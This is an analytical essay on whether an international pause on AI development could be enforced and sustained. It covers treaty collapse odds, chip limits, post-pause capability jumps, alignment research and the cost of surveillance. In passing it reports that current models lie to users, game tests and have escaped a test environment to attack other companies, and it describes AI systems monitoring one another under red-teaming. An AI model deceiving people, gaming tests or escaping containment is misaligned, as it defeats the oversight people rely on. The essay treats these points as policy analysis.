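An imperfect ban could greatly reduce the risk and still leave far too much for a pause to work on its own. Suppose 20,000 researchers each have a one-in-100,000 chance every year of discovering and spreading a method that makes the pause unenforceable. Over ten years, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 86%. If a ban persuaded nine in ten to do something else, the chance would fall to 18%. These odds are invented, and the ban would help less if the remaining 2,000 were the most determined.

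### How long an agreement can last

New START and the Iran nuclear deal both ended for political reasons that no monitoring system could have removed. Russia suspended New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, amid tensions over Ukraine. The Iran deal restricted Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from it in 2018, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its commitments.

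START and its successor, New START, together held for a few decades, according to *Introducing Plan A*, so rivals can keep limits in place for a long time. An AI pause might have to last as long, but it would become easier to break as the compute needed for a dangerous system fell. Suppose a dangerous run takes 100,000 H100s on the day of signing and, as in MIRI's draft, groups of 16 or fewer need no registration. If the number of chips needed falls threefold a year, 16 will be enough after about 8 years. If it falls tenfold a year, that will take less than 4 years, and if research restrictions hold the rate to 1.5-fold, nearly 22. After that, monitors could watch every large site and still miss a dangerous run.

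The agreement might well collapse before then. Plan A estimates a 48% chance that it will collapse or be seriously damaged within ten years. If the yearly risk is constant, the agreement has a 59% chance of lasting 8 years and a 24% chance of lasting 22. Slowing research therefore makes a long pause possible without making it likely.

Scher and colleagues want a pause that could last for decades if necessary. They suggest ending it when alignment researchers have a long record of success, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, and there are strong controls on misuse. They think even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but could also be too short. They also recognise that leaders may be tempted to abandon the pause and build superintelligence themselves because they fear a covert project will do it first. A government that expected enforcement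 to fail in year eight, for example, might have a reason to start preparing in year six.

One reader in the AI Futures Project discussion was more hopeful about a long pause. The reader suggested that the great powers in 2126 might be as friendly as France and Germany are now, and could then restart AI development slowly and safely. That may be right in the long run, but France and Germany fought another world war before they became friendly.

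The better response to the time limit is to need a shorter pause. The decade or two planned in *Introducing Plan A* depends partly on monitored AI systems doing alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt that AI can be trusted with this work, because the systems would have to be already aligned or safely controlled. If they are right, a pause may need to last longer than anyone could enforce it. Monitoring can reassure governments that their rivals are complying, which removes one reason to leave, but it does not affect wars or elections or speed up alignment research.

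### What happens when the pause ends

Progress after a pause can be faster than if the pause had never happened, because developers could almost immediately use the available chips, which Tom Davidson calls "dry tinder," for research and training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the biggest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If a pause lasts two years, the chips available for a run keep growing at that rate, and methods improve threefold a year, the first run afterwards could use 25 times as much compute as the last one before the pause. With the better methods, it would be equivalent to a run 225 times as large. Without a pause, developers would probably have built several models of intermediate size, and safety researchers could have studied each one for warning signs before the next was built. After a sudden restart, they might not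 have that chance.

The jump would have some limits. A large run still takes weeks or months, and developers who had not tried anything at that scale for two years would probably make mistakes. If the pause ended by agreement, governments could also raise the ceiling in small steps, as Plan A proposes, and monitors could make sure that nobody skipped one. This would work well for a planned ending but not for a collapse, when each government would expect its rivals to go as fast as possible.

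The proposed remedy is to limit the supply of chips. In the two-year example, if governments stopped that supply from growing, the jump would fall from 225-fold to 9-fold, all of which would come from better methods. One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion calls a version of this "Plan A*". Methods would keep improving, but much more slowly because researchers would have less compute. The participant thought this might gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures, and someone who replied ranked it among about five plans that could compete with the published one.

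If governments limited chips, people would get less use out of existing AI, and alignment researchers would have fewer AI systems to help them. Governments would also give up Plan A's main advantage over hidden projects, which can copy methods but not chips. Limiting only chips or only methods would not remove both dangers, since more chips make a collapse worse and better methods help anyone who is cheating. A pause without other safeguards would have to restrict both chips and methods.

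A limit on chips would make a pause safer, and it is among the easiest such measures to monitor because so few factories can make chips. But governments would need to impose the limit at the start. If they waited until the agreement was failing, they would be asking rivals to give up their chips when each had the most reason to keep them.

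## What an imperfect pause is worth, and what would have to share the burden

A pause that cannot prevent catastrophe on its own may still make one less likely. Suppose the risk is 20% without a pause and 12% with one. A 12% risk is far too high to rely on the pause alone, but the pause would have removed two fifths of the risk. To show that a pause isn't worth having, a critic has to argue that it would leave the risk unchanged or increase it, or that its drawbacks would outweigh the reduction.

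In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht accepts that partial success is often good progress in politics, but he thinks a partial pause would be worse than none because development would move beyond the reach of democratic governments.

Supporters can make the opposite mistake, since a pause might be necessary but not sufficient. Scher and colleagues call a halt "the only acceptable mitigation" for the risk that misaligned AI takes over. Even if they are right to reject the alternatives, a halt might not work, and they say it is hard to predict how effective their own enforcement measures would be.

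Delay also has some value in itself. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of Plan A, says delay gives society "more time to prepare". Even if nobody used the time well, a catastrophe in 2040 would be better than the same catastrophe in 2030, because everyone would have had ten more years.

### How long alignment research needs

The case for a very long halt is that alignment research has barely started. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues pointed out that developers could not reliably stop their models from lying to users or gaming tests. They expected much harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. They also cited a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.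 They argued that no other industry would accept such odds. They wanted to prepare for a halt of decades because governments could end it early if alignment research went well.

A halt lasting decades needs an agreement that lasts as long. The AI Futures Project calls a complete stop Plan S, and *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the group's view that even a well-run version would "plausibly collapse within a decade or so". The group would prefer Plan S if the agreement were stable and building more capable AI early on did little for safety. It doubts both, so it recommends a slowdown that uses better AI to finish the alignment work sooner.

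*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, describes how this would work. Developers would first have independently trained AI systems monitor one another while human teams constantly tried to defeat the safeguards. They would then build AI systems that matched top human experts and were honest and cooperative, though perhaps not in every situation, and put vast numbers of them to work on alignment. Those systems would help develop successors that people could understand better or even prove safe. Kokotajlo does not expect people to solve these problems in time.

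There is some evidence that AI can help with alignment research. In April 2026 Anthropic had Claude agents work on the open problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

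Much of alignment research has no such score. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, tested whether frontier agents could do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. AI may therefore speed up the well-defined parts of alignment long before it can be trusted to decide whether a superintelligence is safe.

The delay could also be wasted. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* raises the concern that alignment research would be underfunded, because the plan deliberately weakens the incentive to do AI research and includes little about funding safety work. That is a serious gap, because the plan succeeds only if somebody solves alignment.

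Nora Belrose objected in 2023 that a pause would take away the models that alignment researchers learn from. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, she argued, they had no general-purpose system to study, and their theories and toy experiments produced little of use. They made progress once they could try methods on working language models. Some of those methods also made the models more capable, so a ban on capability research might stop safety research too.

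Her comparison fits a pause today less well. Researchers would still have models that have already escaped a test environment and attacked other companies, which gives them plenty to study. The objection would become stronger after several years, when methods that worked on existing models might still fail on more capable ones. Plan A deals with this by raising the ceiling in steps, but a strict halt provides no solution.

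Belrose also thinks that almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden jumps in capability, such as the one that could follow a pause if chips accumulated during it. Limiting chip production would answer much of this objection.

### Who has to stop for a pause to help

Anthropic thinks that slowing AI development would probably be good if it were possible, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. It would stop only if other leading developers verifiably stopped too. This condition protects against the worst kind of partial pause, in which only the careful developers stop.

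It also lets a company support a pause while continuing to build. No existing monitoring regime could give full assurance that everyone had stopped, and if every developer waits for that assurance, none will stop. The value of Anthropic's support therefore depends on how hard it works to make verification possible, which it has promised to do.

In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026) defends careful AI companies that keep going, and criticises the view that they should stop unilaterally and raise awareness, with no plan for what happens if the race continues. He would much prefer a global pause lasting decades. If that fails, he wants the careful companies to stay ahead and then pause together to do alignment research for as long as their joint lead lasts, so a six-month lead would allow a six-month pause. Stopping now would use up that lead on today's models, and researchers could learn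 more from systems close to superintelligence.

Alexander calls this a dangerous plan. The companies would have to recognise the last safe moment, but Scher and colleagues say that nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous capabilities. Several companies might also each believe they were the careful one and race to stay ahead of the others.

Leicht worries that politicians would pass only a domestic pause. Writing a week after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their data centre bill in March 2026, he argued that a pause could win a majority in Congress only with support from people who worry about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, and that most of these groups have more influence than people who worry about catastrophe. To reach a compromise, politicians might drop measures such as the export ban. They would also want a victory before the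 presidential primaries and would leave the treaty for later.

Leicht also thinks the present situation is unusually good and that a pause could ruin it. Progress depends on enormous data centres that governments can see, several private companies share the lead, and democracies control most of the supply chain. He would start with transparency rules and whistleblower protections, then build up independent auditing and use the auditors' findings to write narrow safety rules.

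Events have weakened part of his case. He argued that the bill could not make a milder proposal look reasonable, because no moderate politicians wanted a gentler pause. Since then, employees of the frontier companies have asked for the ability to pace development, and by September the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) was assessing new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others. His warning about a purely domestic pause is still a good argument against passing the easier, domestic half of the policy first, but not against negotiating a pause with China.

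### Preparing society for capable AI

Kapoor and colleagues think that AI companies and many of their critics focus too much on how fast AI improves. They expect capable models to remain widely available, and people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology. They therefore want many kinds of defence, of which alignment is only one, and consider society's resilience the most neglected. They agree that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they don't think preserving things as they are should be a goal in itself. One of their examples of that goal is resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

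Resilience helps against models that people have already downloaded, which no pause can do. It would also remain if an agreement collapsed.

Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may be cheap to carry out and almost impossible to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers might get the tools first. Better hospitals or software would also do little against a superintelligence that nobody controlled.

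This is a strong reply to calls for resilience instead of a pause. But Kapoor and colleagues ask for a mixture of defences, and a pause could make the other defences work better. Anthropic reports that cyber defenders who use its models now find vulnerabilities faster than they can fix them, and more time would help them catch up.

### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose that somebody eventually builds a dangerous system, and that the risk of catastrophe depends on who builds it first. If c is the chance that a less careful developer does, r the risk if a careful developer does, and s the risk if a less careful one does, then

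risk = (1 − c) × r + c × s

The table sets s at 50% throughout, and all its figures are invented. Without a pause, a careful developer is probably ahead. A leaky pause gives less careful developers a better chance of taking the lead, but safety work during the delay can halve the risk from careful developers.

| Case | Less careful developer is first (c) | Risk if a careful developer is first (r) | Total risk |
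|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 10% | 20% | 23% |
| Leaky pause, delay used for safety work | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| Leaky pause, delay wasted | 20% | 20% | 26% |
| Leaky pause, delay used, but the lead passes to others | 50% | 10% | 30% |

Whether a pause reduces the total risk depends on c, the chance that a less careful developer gets there first. If safety work halves r, the risk from careful developers' own systems, the pause reduces the total risk as long as c stays below about 33%. If c is above 46%, the pause would increase the total risk even if those systems were perfectly safe. Even when c is low, the pause reduces the risk only if someone uses the delay for safety work. Otherwise, it can at best postpone the same risk.

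People who disagree about pausing would put very different numbers into the formula. Someone close to MIRI's view might set r at 90% and s at 95%, because they think any developer would probably cause a catastrophe. The risk without a pause would then be about 91%. A pause that raised c to 50% but halved r would still reduce the risk to 70%, so even a bad pause would be worth having.

An optimist might set r at 2% and s at 20%, for a risk of 3.8% without a pause. Raising c to 20% and halving r would increase that risk to 4.8%. In the optimist's view, careful developers are already so safe that the main danger is that they lose the lead. Anthropic's condition makes most sense to people whose views lie between these two, because for them a pause could help a great deal or do real harm, depending on who joins.

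### What could share the burden

Other safeguards are most useful when they cover the particular ways in which a pause is likely to fail.

| How the pause fails | What could cover the failure | What might still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A covert project builds an advanced system | Alignment methods that anyone can use | A developer who ignores them |
| A covert project steals a leading model | Security for model parameters | Models that anyone can download |
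| Someone misuses an existing model | Defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses | Attacks that cost far less to launch than to stop |
| The agreement collapses or ends suddenly | Preparation for a gradual restart | Governments that race anyway |

**Alignment research** is the only one of these that could make an advanced system safe after someone has built it. Its methods have to be quick and easy to apply, because people rushing a covert project will not spend a year on safety. Governments could protect the research from neglect by deciding in advance where money and chips go, as IFP proposes for companies that cross a risk threshold.

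**Security for model parameters** keeps breakout times long. In the default course of the scenario in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, AI goes from the level of top experts to superintelligence in only two months, though a covert project with fewer chips would take longer. IFP recommends that American defence and intelligence agencies agree on security guidelines and test them in a government facility.

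**Defences against misuse** have to work whether or not the pause does. Faster software patching, stockpiles of protective equipment and earlier detection of new viruses would also help against ordinary criminals and natural epidemics, so money spent on them would not be wasted if the risks from AI turned out to be small.

Preparing for a restart may deserve more attention than it gets. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* quotes the AI Futures Project's estimate that a covert project has about a 10% chance of reaching the level of top experts undetected before 2040. The group thinks the deal is about five times as likely to collapse or badly weaken by then. Governments could agree at the start on how large the first new training runs would be, which tests a model would have to pass before the next step, and a requirement to give several months' notice before resuming. A government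 that left the deal in a crisis might ignore these terms, but its laboratories would at least have the tests ready.

Governments could begin most of this work before a pause and without an agreement with China. IFP proposes giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and having it write guidelines for rapid improvements in capability. IFP also wants the government and industry to build a fully verifiable data centre, which would make a later pause easier to monitor.

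### What strict monitoring would cost

The alternative to sharing the burden is much stricter monitoring, which has its own drawbacks. A critic of the AI Futures Project objects that Plan A would let governments read nearly everything people ask AI systems to do, because monitors would tap the cables in data centres. If most businesses and politicians came to rely on AI, governments could see almost all economic and political life. Plan A does provide for some consumer AI services that keep no record of conversations, but it limits the fully private ones to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, compared with up to 100 billion for computing without that protection.

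Alexander thinks such fears are exaggerated. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares Plan A's chip rules to American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections. Under Plan A, nobody would need a licence for a laptop. He also points out that AI companies already read some of their users' conversations. Early in 2026, it emerged that about a dozen OpenAI employees had debated whether to warn the police about a user who later killed eight people in Canada, and that the company had decided against it.

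The comparison with medicines works well for registering chips but poorly for monitoring their use, because pharmacy inspectors count pills but don't listen to patients talking to their doctors. One of the plan's authors told the critic that the plan would still work if it allowed far more private computing. That may be true if there are other safeguards. But if a pause were the only safeguard, someone could hide a forbidden training run in any private data centre, at least until engineers had finished devices that can check a computation without revealing it.

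Monitoring also gives power to whoever runs it. The same critic notes that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes between the United States and China. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job, American regulators want to ban the method, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. Governments could also keep the parts of the plan that give them control and drop the parts that spread power. Alexander concedes that they might ban new open-weight models without making companies publish their research.

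Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse their agreement, but think the present course is more dangerous because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That comparison is persuasive to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but for others the powers that monitoring gives governments are the more certain danger. IFP therefore wants governments to avoid setting up regulatory systems they are likely to misuse.

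A pause would also delay some of the benefits of AI, including new medicines and faster economic growth, though people could keep finding new uses for existing models. If a five-year pause held back treatments that would have saved two million lives a year, ten million people would die who could have been saved. Reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would save about 80 million lives on average, easily enough to justify the delay, but reducing it by a tenth of a point would save eight million, fewer than the pause would lose. These figures are invented too, and they leave out future generations. Counting them would make the case for a pause much stronger.

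People would lose more privacy as monitoring had to cover smaller and smaller machines. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary consumer computers, and say that trying would be morally undesirable.
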